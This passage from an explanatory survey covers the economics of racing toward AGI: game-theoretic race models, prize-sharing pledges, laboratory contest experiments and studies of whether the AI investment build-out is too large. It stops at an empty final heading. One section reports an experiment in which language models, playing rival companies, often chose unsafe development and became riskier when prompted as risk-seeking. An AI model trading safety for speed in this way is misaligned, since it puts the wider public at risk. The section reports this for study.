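Tan's result depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will deploy. If each side could count on the other to hold back, it would lose $20 billion by deploying and nothing by holding back, so both would hold back. In a 2025 RAND model that Tan discusses, mutual restraint is stable when the cost of unsafe AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that this describes the choice before a race begins, not during one. The thresholds are also based on payoffs at a single moment, so they leave out the safety that further research would add.

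In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two evenly matched firms pause while AI is only slightly ahead of safety research and race once it is far ahead. They may race even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI can.

### Pledging the prize in advance

If fear of losing drives the race, making the loss smaller should slow it. In Tan's example, guaranteeing the follower 44% of the prize raises the competitive threshold to the planner's. Tan also proposes a liability that only the deploying side bears. It would have to be $800 billion, twice one side's loss in a disaster. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much in advance but argues that a smaller sum would still help.

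In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause, a version of prize-sharing in which AI firms promise to donate a large part of any extraordinary profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which firms give up safety to get ahead. The more of the prize the firms pledge, the less each gains by winning, and if they pledge all of it, no firm has a reason to give up safety.

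Firms may want to sign the pledge. In one example, two firms mind losing half as much as they mind a disaster, and each can draw a capability of up to 2. Without a pledge, the risk of disaster is 23%, and each firm's expected payoff is 0.58, where 1 is the value of winning safely. If both pledge everything to causes that they value at 70% of keeping the money, the risk falls to zero and each firm's expected payoff rises to 0.7. Both firms gain as long as they value the donations at more than about 58% of keeping the money.

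A dangerous race makes the clause more attractive because there is more to gain from safety. If losing is as bad as a disaster, firms gain from the clause even when they value donated money at only 30% of money they keep. A firm with a narrow lead may also want a clause after everyone's capabilities become known. If the firms pledged 77% of the prize to the same causes as before, a leader whose system is 30% likely to be safe could choose full safety, and its expected payoff would rise from 0.3 to 0.77.

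The clause takes effect only if everyone signs it, and the winner then has to honor it. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm rich enough to owe the money might also be powerful enough to avoid paying. Their model leaves out development costs. In a fixed-prize contest, sharing the prize reduces spending, so a strong clause might leave firms with little reason to build the system at all.

### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

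Laboratories might rush even if speed didn't help them win, because they want the benefits sooner and bear only part of the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates these motives.

Gan models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Three laboratories each choose how much of their computing power to use to make AI more capable. Going more slowly gives safety research longer to make each later stage less dangerous, but it also exposes everyone to each stage for longer. In Gan's main scenario, the first effect is larger, so going more slowly reduces the total danger, which Gan measures by adding up the monthly hazard (the rate at which a disaster might occur).

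If the three laboratories followed a common rule to maximise their joint payoff, they would accept another month's delay whenever it reduced the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A laboratory racing against the others accepts the delay only if it reduces the hazard by about 8.3 points. Of that threshold, 0.25 points come from impatience, 0.5 from ignoring the two-thirds of the added hazard that falls on its rivals, and 7.5 from the better odds of winning without the delay.

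The table shows what happens when Gan removes one or both of the last two forces.

| Forces at work besides impatience | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contest and ignored hazard | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Ignored hazard only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

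How much of the gap between 75% and 6% is due to the contest depends on whether Gan removes it first or second. Removing it first closes 91% of the gap, removing it second closes only 39%, and the average is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other: a laboratory that ignores most of the hazard gives too little weight to the danger it adds by improving its odds of winning.

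These results come from a scenario, not measurements. The 75% chance of catastrophe comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With a 25% chance instead, the contest's average share falls to 44%. Gan also chose the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would put half their computing power into capability research, which largely guarantees that the contest looks important in the main scenario. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, no contest strength makes the laboratories race that fast.

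Gan's model suggests that one laboratory's restraint would achieve little. If one slowed to the pace of the common rule, the other two would still use 35% of their computing power for capability research, and the risk would fall only to 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful because in their model a firm that credibly commits to caution makes its rivals more cautious too. Gan also finds that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, would not slow the race, because it requires safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

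Publishing research would work better in this model. If every laboratory released its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, laboratories would publish late or keep some work private, and foreign competitors would read what they published.

Gan's common rule leaves out people outside the laboratories, whom advanced AI could help or harm. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. It considers the interests of people alive today and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many assumptions, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly. A planner who shared this view would want development to go much faster than the rule allows.

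### Whether speed pays even the racer

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, questions whether AI developers are in a race at all. That depends on what they stand to gain, and although they are certainly rushing, this doesn't show that rushing is in their interest. Grace compares them to cities that each haul a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers.

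The results of Tan's model depend heavily on the assumption that the first deployment ends the game, so only one system can cause a disaster. Suppose instead that both sides can deploy and that each system has an independent 20% chance of causing a disaster. If both deploy, the risk rises to 36%, and each side expects to lose $132 billion, assuming an even chance at the prize. A side that stays out while its rival deploys expects to lose only $80 billion. Each side then does better by holding back, whatever the other does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, likewise notes that if a loser's AI can also cause a disaster, a pause by both sides may be the only equilibrium.

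Grace's objection matters most when developers use the race to justify risks to other people or to dismiss cooperation as hopeless. It is weaker for the years before AGI, when a company can profit from releasing a better model first with little risk of catastrophe. Moving fast may be profitable for each of those releases but still be a mistake for AGI itself.

The table compares the three types of contest. The entries for AI races apply to the race for AGI. A race to prove a theorem with AI is closer to an ordinary innovation race.

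| | Rent-seeking | Innovation race | AI race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the prize | It already exists | The winner creates it, often only a little sooner than a rival would have | The winner partly creates it and partly takes it from rivals, and it may turn out to be a disaster |
| What is hidden | Rivals' spending and how much they value the prize | Rivals' spending and progress, and whether the goal is feasible | The same, and how safe each system is |
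| What is wasted | Most of the spending, unless it is useful in itself | Duplicate attempts, and speed that costs more than it is worth | The same, and safety given up for speed |
| Direction of the error | Too much spending | Too much in a close race for one invention, but too little in research as a whole | Too much speed if disaster is likely and shared, but possibly too little investment if it is not |

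## Laboratory experiments on contests and AI races

The models predict what rational players would spend on a prize. When economists pay people to play the same contests, most groups spend more than predicted, and some spend more than the prize is worth.

### Spending in lottery contests

In a standard experiment, a computer sorts students into small groups and gives each student some money, called an endowment. Each student secretly decides how much of it to spend on trying to win a prize. The computer then draws a winner, with odds in proportion to spending. The students may play 30 rounds. Many experimenters change the groups after every round, because students who keep meeting the same opponents may learn to cooperate by spending less.

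In *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, Sheremeta (2013) reviewed 30 lottery contest experiments and found significant overspending in 28 of them. In the median experiment, players spent 72% more than the equilibrium amount. At that rate, four players competing for a prize would together spend 129% of its value, so the average player would lose money.

In one of Sheremeta's experiments, groups of four competed for a prize of 120 points. In equilibrium, each player spends 22.5 points and the group spends 75% of the prize. Players who could spend up to 60 points spent 29.3 on average, so groups spent an average of 98% of the prize. Their average profit was 0.7 points, compared with 7.5 in equilibrium.

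Overspending grows with the number of players. The table shows total spending as a share of the prize in an experiment by Wooyoung Lim and colleagues.

| Players | Total in equilibrium | Overspending | Actual total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 30% | 65% |
| 4 | 75% | 61% | 121% |
| 9 | 89% | 230% | 293% |

### Why people overspend

One explanation for overspending is that people make mistakes. A confused player who picks a random amount up to the endowment spends half of it on average. That is 30 points from an endowment of 60, which is above the equilibrium of 22.5, and 20 points from an endowment of 40, which is below it. Sheremeta tried both endowments, and average spending fell from 29.3 points with the larger one to 21.0 with the smaller. But the smaller endowment also made players poorer, which may have made them more careful. Mistakes would also explain why overspending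 grows with the size of the group, since equilibrium spending per player falls as rivals join, while the average random choice stays the same.

Mistakes of this size cost a player very little. If three players spend 22.5 points and the fourth spends 29.3, the fourth gives up only about half a point of expected profit. When all four spend 29.3, almost all the profit disappears. Players also find it hard to learn from experience because after each round they see only whether they won.

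Wrong guesses about a rival's hidden spending can't explain overspending in a lottery contest between two players. If the prize is $100 million, each player spends $25 million in equilibrium. A player who expects its rival to spend $40 million does best to spend $23.2 million, and one who expects $10 million does best to spend $21.6 million. Any wrong guess should therefore lower spending. People also overspend when they see the rival's spending before choosing their own.

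Some people may enjoy winning for its own sake. After 30 rounds with a prize of 120 points, Sheremeta asked players to compete once more for a prize of zero, and more than 40% of them still spent something. Players who spent more in this round had also tended to spend more when the prize was real, although the correlation was modest (0.31). Enjoyment of winning isn't the only possible explanation, because some players may have been confused or thought the experimenter expected them to spend.

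Others may care about doing better than their rivals. In the $100 million contest, if A raises its spending from $25 million to $30 million, it lowers its own expected profit by about $0.5 million and B's by about $4.5 million. Someone who wants to finish ahead of B may accept that loss. Shakun Mago and colleagues estimated that 67% of their players behaved as if they cared about relative standing.

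Two changes to the rules help separate these causes. Subhasish Chowdhury and colleagues divided the prize in proportion to spending instead of drawing a winner. This left each player's expected profit unchanged, but spending moved closer to equilibrium. The change removes both the thrill of winning and the confusing role of luck, so it can't show which matters more. In another experiment, people overspent less against computer opponents whose choices they knew in advance. They may have cared less about beating a computer, or they may have been less confused about what their opponents would do. Mistakes probably explain much of the overspending, since they account for the effects of both endowment and group size, but they are unlikely to be the only cause.

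People who dislike losses more spend less in these contests, so fear of losing money doesn't explain overspending. People also spend less when they have earned their endowment or receive it in instalments. Communication has a stronger effect, as two contestants who can talk to each other usually agree to spend almost nothing.

### All-pay auctions and the dollar auction

Overspending can be even greater when the highest spender always wins. Gneezy and Smorodinsky (2006), in *All-pay auctions*, had 120 students compete in groups of 4, 8 or 12 for a prize of 100 points. Each group played ten rounds, and an assistant read out all the bids after each round. In theory, a group should spend more than the prize in about half of its rounds, but the groups did so in 141 of 150 rounds.

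Groups of 12 spent 490 points on average in the first round and 240 in the last, while groups of four went from 250 to 205. Experience therefore reduced spending, but after ten rounds the groups still spent at least twice the value of the prize. By then, only about four players per group were bidding, regardless of group size. The average winning bid was around 90 points, so a typical winner made a small profit and the losers bore the cost. Over the ten rounds, 102 of the 120 students lost money and only four made a profit.

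In all-pay auction experiments with only two players, spending is often close to the theoretical prediction. This is somewhat reassuring for a race between two serious contenders, but less so if a dozen firms are competing for the same market.

In these auctions, each player bids once per round, without seeing the other bids. In the dollar auction, which the economist Martin Shubik described in 1971, players see each other's bids and can raise their own. The highest bidder wins a dollar, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their own bid. Suppose you have bid 95 cents and your rival bids a dollar. You lose 95 cents if you stop, but only 5 cents if you bid $1.05 and your rival stops. Your rival faces the same choice after your bid, so the bidding can go far beyond a dollar.

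Each step in this escalation can be reasonable. Raising a bid from 95 cents to $1.05 costs an extra 10 cents, which is worth paying if there is more than a 10% chance that the rival will stop. The mistake may be entering the auction at all, or expecting the rival to give up sooner than it does. The escalation depends on each player knowing when it is behind, so the auction is a better model of a race to announce larger data centres than of secret work on a theorem.

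### What players do when they see a rival's early bid

In *Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, Goel, Yan and Zeidel (2025) tested how information about a rival's early spending affects total spending. Pairs of players bid in a two-stage all-pay auction for a prize of 20 dirhams (about $5), and each player could spend up to 40 dirhams across both stages. Between the stages, players learned something about each other's first bid.

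In the experiment, 180 students in Abu Dhabi each played five rounds under each of four feedback rules, changing opponents after every round. In theory, total spending averages 20 dirhams under all four rules.

| What players learned after the first stage | Average total spending above the prize |
| --- | --- |
| The rival's exact bid | 7.2% |
| Which of the two had bid more | 8.7% |
| Whether the rival had bid at least 5 dirhams | 7.0% |
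| Whether the rival had bid at least 10 dirhams | 7.6% |

The differences are not statistically significant. Each average has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a small effect, but a large one is unlikely.

Seeing the rival's bid affected who kept going. Players who had already spent more were less likely to stop, even though past spending should not influence the second bid. When players knew the rival's exact bid, every additional 2 dirhams that both had already spent lowered a player's chance of stopping by about five percentage points. A player who trailed by 5 dirhams was roughly 18 percentage points more likely to stop than one who was level, compared with a predicted difference of 25 points.

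These results don't show whether secrecy raises or lowers spending, because players had some information about the first bids in every round that Goel and colleagues compared. They hid the first bids completely only in five practice rounds. There is better evidence on hiding the number of rivals. Luke Boosey, Philip Brookins and Dmitry Ryvkin found in 2017 that overspending falls significantly when players don't know this number and it may be zero.

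### People in an AI race

Two experiments from 2026 use a game about AI development that measures how much risk players take, not how much money they spend. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time, then saw each other's choice. A safe choice moved a company forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

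The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. Players also earned up to 2.4 points per round, and always earned more by choosing the unsafe option. At the end, a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Suppose the cap is 90% and the race lasts nine rounds. Two players who always choose safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses unsafe once, that player wins the race with a 10% risk of a setback and can expect about 99 points. But if both always choose unsafe, each can expect about 7 points.

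The main analysis covered 338 players. They chose the unsafe option 64% of the time with a cap of 10%, and 56% of the time with a cap of either 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% cap later, and the difference in unsafe choices between it and the other two caps is fairly small (about a third of a standard deviation).

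The clearest other pattern was that people followed their rivals. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had chosen unsafe in the previous round, which is enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%.

The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. In one analysis, each step of lead cut a player's odds of choosing unsafe by about a quarter, but only when both players had chosen safe in the previous round. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out first-round choices (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen unsafe and its rival had not, the estimated odds of another unsafe choice rose slightly with the player's lead.

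The rules may also have produced part of the effect. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could choose the unsafe option without risk and earn more each round. In a real race, a company that is far behind could still cause an accident.

Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure. They may be right, but every player in their experiment had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. The case for letting companies verify each other's safety is somewhat stronger, because players responded clearly to what their rivals had just done.

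### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself, which produced 420 records to compare with those of 340 people. In the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

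The table shows how often players chose the unsafe option under each cap. The figures for people exclude the first round. The benchmark comes from a simulation in which players copy whichever of four simple strategies earns the most.

| Player | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated benchmark | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
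| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The cap affected people's choices far less than it affected the benchmark. Claude Opus 5 came closest to the benchmark at the two extremes, choosing unsafe almost every time with a cap of 10% and almost never with a cap of 90%. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people, but it responded much less to its rival's previous choice.

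Pham and colleagues also sorted the records into 11 common patterns of play. People showed all 11, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. Some of this difference is expected, because 340 different people should vary more than one model playing 60 times. A fairer comparison would have the same person play many races.

When the prompt described a company's executive as risk-seeking instead of cautious, the share of unsafe choices rose by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Human players' risk attitudes, measured before the game, had almost no connection with their choices. How cautious an AI agent is in such a race may therefore depend heavily on its owner's instructions.

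It isn't clear how well the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model that wasn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Five of the seven models are also small, cheap versions, so the results may not hold for the strongest systems.

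Risk-taking didn't rise steadily with the number of players. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16% of the time in races with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. The payoffs and prompt length also changed with the number of players, so these figures don't isolate the effect of competition.

### From students to company boards

A student in these experiments decides alone, within minutes, how to use a few dollars from the experimenter. A board that approves a $10 billion data centre has advisers, months to deliberate and shareholders to answer to, which might make it more careful. But a board also spends other people's money, and it can't practise first. In the experiment by Gneezy and Smorodinsky, groups of 12 halved their spending over ten rounds, whereas a company may get only one chance to compete for a new market.

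The larger problem is that experimenters set the value of the prize, whereas nobody knows what leadership in AI is worth. A company that spends twice as much as an outsider thinks sensible may be overspending, as the students did, or it may expect a larger prize. Overspending is common in experiments even when the rules are simple and the value of the prize is certain, which is a reason to doubt that real contests reach equilibrium. But we can't use these experiments to estimate how much of the billions spent on AI is wasted.

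None of the experiments described here combines hidden spending with doubt about whether anyone can succeed. In the lottery contests and all-pay auctions, somebody always gets the prize. In the AI races, players see each other's choices after every round, and the only doubt at the end is whether a setback will wipe out the winner's earnings. *Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation*, by Cary Deck and Erik Kimbrough, may come closer, since its design follows Halac and colleagues' model, in which laboratories don't know whether the goal is feasible.

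## Estimates from company accounts and markets: is the AI build-out too large?

To judge whether the AI build-out is too large, economists have to estimate what leadership in AI is worth or how much of one firm's gain is another's loss. Two 2026 papers try to do this with real data and reach opposite conclusions.

### What the largest firms spend

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft together invested more than $210 billion between July and September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald (2026) compiled this figure from the companies' reports in *Follow the CAPEX*. The figure covers data centres, servers and other long-lasting assets, including some that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

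The table shows how much each firm planned to invest in 2026, in billions of dollars, and how the plans changed during the year. Microsoft's January figure is an estimate.

| Firm | Plan in January | Plan in July | Plan in October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more | 175 | 170 |
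| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Microsoft reduced its plan in October because other companies were late in delivering capacity. The four firms now invest most of the cash their businesses generate. They had $62 billion left over in the year to September, down from $209 billion a year earlier, and Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each invested more cash in the latest quarter than their operations generated.

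The Bank for International Settlements expects the five largest data-centre companies to spend over $1 trillion on AI in 2025 and 2026 combined (*Annual Economic Report 2026*). *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) puts US spending on data centres and chip factories at about 1% of national income in mid-2025. The increase was about as large as in the American shale oil boom and only half as large as in the computer boom of the 1990s. But the largest firms' investment has nearly doubled since mid-2025, so the comparison is out of date.

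By a rough calculation, the four firms' investment in 2026 alone would have to bring in about $165 billion a year, after running costs such as electricity, to earn a 10% return. Alphabet puts about 65% of its technical investment into servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and 35% into data centres, which last between seven and 40. If all four firms divide $730 billion in this way and the data centres last 20 years, the assets lose about $92 billion of their value each year. A 10% return would take another $73 billion in the first year.

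### A contest model that finds too much investment

In *The AI investment race*, the BIS economist Rungcharoenkitkul treats the boom as a contest among AI firms for a few dominant market positions. Each firm commits capital to improve its chance of winning one. Part of each firm's expected gain is business taken from rivals, so together the firms commit more than the technology's returns justify.

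Timing makes the problem worse, because a firm that invests early gets a head start but must commit its money before anyone knows how productive the technology will be. The boom can then continue only if AI delivers strong results, and a larger boom leads to a deeper bust if revenue falls short.

Debt adds to the losses in a bust. A firm that has borrowed to buy AI hardware may have to sell it to repay its lenders when the most likely buyers, other AI firms, are in the same trouble. Firms also finance one another. For example, a chip maker may buy a stake in an AI laboratory that promises to spend the money on its chips. If the laboratory fails, the chip maker loses both its stake and a customer. Rungcharoenkitkul finds that one firm's failure can spread through such links, especially when a few firms are at the centre of the network.

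Rungcharoenkitkul sets the model's parameters using company accounts and publicly announced deals. Under conservative assumptions, competing firms in the model invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount. They invest about three times the efficient amount if demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices bring in fewer additional sales.

When a firm adds computing capacity, demand determines how much of its extra revenue comes from rivals. Suppose five firms each sell $100 billion of computing a year, and one adds capacity equal to 1% of the industry total. The price falls until customers use all the capacity. If demand is elastic enough for total revenue to rise by 0.8%, the firm gains $4.8 billion a year, of which $0.8 billion comes from its rivals. If total revenue rises by only 0.3%, the firm still gains $4.3 billion, but $2.8 billion of that comes from its rivals. The firm has almost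 as much reason to build in the second case, although the industry's revenue rises by only $1.5 billion instead of $4 billion.

If the ratio of 1.5 held for the $730 billion that the four largest firms plan to invest in 2026, the efficient amount would be about $490 billion and the excess about $240 billion. At a ratio of three, the excess would be about $490 billion. Only part of the excess is waste, because the additional data centres are still useful. If the value of another dollar of investment fell steadily from $1 at the efficient level to 40 cents at the actual level, the waste at a ratio of 1.5 would be about $73 billion.

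The BIS annual report uses the same kind of model to consider total investment of between $2 trillion and $4.5 trillion from 2025 to 2030. This range includes the $3 trillion to $4 trillion that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has projected. As investment rises, the industry's surplus shrinks, and it could turn negative if AI proved half as productive as expected and some of the financing fell through. BIS economists compare the boom to the canal and railway manias of the 19th century and the dotcom boom of the 1990s. In each case, a real breakthrough attracted more capital than commercial returns could justify, and a recession followed.

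The ratios of 1.5 and three come from a model, not from measurements. Firms in the model overinvest because they are competing for a few dominant positions. Company accounts help show how strong that effect would be, but not whether such positions exist.

### A market study that finds too little

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* first estimates how strongly customers respond to an AI model's price and capability. It uses weekly sales data from between 2024 and 2026 from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing a single line of text.

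A firm that improves its model ignores both the profit that rivals lose and the benefit that users don't pay for. According to the paper's main estimate, the rivals' loss is 74% of the users' gain.

In round figures, an improvement worth $3 million to the firm also gives users $2 million of benefit that they don't pay for and costs rivals $1.5 million in profit. A planner would therefore value it at $3.5 million, 17% more than the firm does. This doesn't mean that firms should invest 17% more, because the right amount also depends on how quickly further improvements become more expensive.

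The users' gain exceeds the rivals' loss because some users switch from models that earn the leading firms nothing. Many of these are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When someone gives up a free model for a better commercial one, the user gains but no leading firm loses a sale. If each leading firm has a share s of the market and the alternatives together have a share s0, the rivals' loss as a share of the users' gain is:

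(1 − s0 − s)/(1 − s)

With s at 27% and s0 at 19%, this is 74%. It is below 100% whenever anyone uses the alternatives, so if firms set prices as the demand model assumes, the model guarantees that they invest too little, and the data determine only by how much. Other estimates of price sensitivity and profit margins give figures from 15% to 89%.

### Why the two estimates disagree

The table compares the main assumptions.

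| | *The AI investment race* | *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What firms invest in | Mostly data centres and hardware | Better AI models |
| What they compete for | A few dominant positions | Customers who can switch at any time |
| How rivals behave | They race to commit capital early | They don't respond in the main estimate |
| What can go wrong | Low revenue, debt and forced sales | Nothing comparable |

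Whether users' gains are counted probably matters most. In the BIS annual report, the surplus is the industry's revenue minus its investment and debt payments, which leaves out what users gain beyond the price they pay. In the example of the five computing firms, the new capacity also lowers prices for existing customers, saving them about $1 billion a year if demand is more elastic and $3.5 billion if it is less. Once customers' gains are included, the capacity is worth about $5 billion a year to society in both cases, which is more than the firm earns from it. A firm can therefore invest more than is best for the industry but still less than is best for society.

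That conclusion depends on customers using the new capacity. If the machines stand idle because demand is lower than expected, users gain nothing. They also gain little if a firm uses its machines to repeat a training run that a rival has already completed.

Both papers may be right about the investments they study. Firms could do too little to improve their models and still build too many data centres. A planner might even want laboratories to build better models with fewer machines, by sharing results instead of duplicating one another's work.

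The disagreement may also come from how rivals respond to each other. When one firm improves its model, others may work harder to catch up, or they may give up. To test this, the depreciation paper includes a game in which two firms decide each month whether to release a new model. When a release costs 0.6% of the market's annual revenue, each firm releases four models a year, while a planner would want between six and 12. Two firms that maximised their joint profit would release three each. Allowing for rivals' responses therefore doesn't reverse the paper's result.

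This is only weak evidence about the data-centre race, because firms in the game choose when to release models but not how much to spend on research. The best possible model improves at a fixed rate whatever they do. The game also has no equilibrium of the kind the paper considers when release costs are between 1% and 3% of annual revenue, because the firms' best responses keep changing.

Imitation strengthens the case that firms invest too little. The 17% estimate excludes what rivals learn from a firm's improvements, which would further benefit others, as it does in most research. Copying can also improve the alternatives. If open-weight models kept catching up as they did between 2024 and 2026, the planner would value an improvement about a third more than the firm does.

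Both estimates depend on how long a lead lasts. If a lead lasts a decade, it is worth a great deal, so firms will spend heavily to take it from one another. If customers leave as soon as a better model appears, being first once is worth less, but a firm has to keep investing to keep them.

### What the firms expect to earn

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, infer firms' expectations from their investment. The five largest US technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025, and forecasters expected them to invest roughly twice as much in 2026. Wachter and Wachter reason that such spending would risk bankruptcy unless the firms expected profits to grow in proportion. They use a model of the economy that allows for rare productivity booms to calculate how large a boom would explain the investment projected through 2027.

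This method can show what firms believe, but their beliefs may be wrong or even incompatible with each other. Suppose four firms each expect to win 40% of a market worth $1 trillion. Each can justify spending up to $400 billion, so together they might spend $1.6 trillion. In equilibrium, their expected shares would add up to no more than 100%, but the overspending in laboratory contests is a reason to doubt that real firms are in equilibrium.

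Executives often say they fear having too little capacity more than having too much. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors in 2024 that underinvesting was a much greater risk than overinvesting, partly because the company could find other uses for spare capacity. In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that being late to superintelligence would be worse. Andy Jassy of Amazon said in October 2026 that spreading the investment over 25 years might be more convenient, but "that's not the world that we live in", as Fitzgerald reports.

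This reasoning can be sound for each firm and still lead to waste. Suppose a firm can spend $50 billion on data centres that it will need only if demand is high. In that case, they will win the firm $200 billion of business, of which $120 billion would otherwise have gone to rivals with spare capacity. The firm should build if the chance of high demand is above 25%. For the industry, the data centres create only $80 billion of new business, so they are worth building only if the chance is above 62.5%.

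Microsoft has described a more cautious approach. According to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, its finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company matches processor purchases to the length of customers' contracts, which reduces the risk of overinvesting. But some of its data-centre leases last up to 20 years, and customers' contracts are unlikely to last that long.

Lenders and shareholders seem to have different expectations of AI companies. Aldasoro and colleagues found that investment funds charged AI companies 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate, compared with 6.1 points for other borrowers. This suggests that lenders considered AI loans about as risky as other loans, while share prices implied exceptional profits. Lenders may have underestimated the risk, or shareholders may have overestimated the profits. But the mismatch may be smaller than it looks, because lenders don't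 share in exceptional profits.

An unnecessary data centre displaces whatever people would have built or bought instead. The economist Jason Furman, a former adviser to President Obama, calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up only 4% of the economy. He suggested that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower, and growth elsewhere might have made up roughly half the difference, though that figure was a very rough guess.

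Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of large language models, predicted in 2024 that AI models would become a commodity. He expected that price wars would keep revenue low, that profits would be elusive and that the financial bubble might burst. His argument relied partly on the claim that larger models were bringing diminishing returns, which is hard to reconcile with what AI systems have since achieved in mathematics. His economic prediction could still be right even if that claim is wrong, because competition can remove the profit from a very capable product.

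### Does one firm take the market?

A typical leading model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, loses half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. Newer models from rivals take about four fifths of the lost share. In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80% of the marketplace's paid revenue. Four weeks after Anthropic released a newer version, the older one had lost three quarters of that share, though rivals were also releasing comparable models at the time.

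Firms keep their positions much longer than models do. Anthropic had the highest revenue on the marketplace in 106 of 116 weeks, with a share that ranged from a third to two thirds. But no single firm took the whole market, and three developers each had more than 5% of revenue throughout the year to May 2026.

Technical leads also fade, and about 60% of the lead a developer gains from a release is gone after a year. The developer's revenue doesn't measurably fall over the same period, though the estimate is imprecise. Leading developers keep their customers by releasing one model after another.

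This resembles the long contests that Deng and colleagues describe, in which a leader may lose its position at any time and both sides keep spending. The paper estimates that at least three quarters of developers' yearly spending on new versions only replaces value that competition has destroyed. That is discouraging for investors, but the spending isn't all waste, because old models lose their value when users get better ones.

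Training costs are hard to recover in the time available. To pay for its training, a model that costs $100 million to $1 billion to train has to be earning at a rate of roughly $0.3 billion to $3 billion a year within a month of its launch. In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, minus the cost of running their models, probably didn't cover their existing models' loss in value. OpenAI's would have if the company hadn't also paid to serve free users.

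Price data partly support Marcus's prediction. Competition has made AI much cheaper, but so far it has not kept revenue low. The price of a given level of capability on the marketplace falls by 71% a year, almost entirely because new models offer more for the same money. Developers rarely cut the prices of models already on sale. Total revenue on the marketplace grew about twelvefold during a typical leading model's first year.

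Open-weight models limit what a winner can charge. Between early 2024 and May 2026, the capability gap between the best model and the best open-weight model roughly halved. By the paper's estimate of demand, the best model would have outsold an open-weight rival at the same price by about eight to one with the early 2024 gap, and by about three to one with the May 2026 gap.

These figures describe customers who can easily switch. OpenRouter doesn't cover large companies with negotiated contracts or consumer products such as ChatGPT. Even on OpenRouter, loyalty varies by use. A leading model's share halves in nine weeks for programming and seven months for role-play, but doesn't decline during the first year for translation. A dominant position may be worth much more in a market where switching is difficult.

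The evidence therefore fits a market with a few dominant firms better than one where a single winner takes all, and dominant firms must spend heavily to keep their positions. If firms are investing as though one of them will own the whole market, they are probably overestimating what the winner would gain.

### How much of the spending rivals can see

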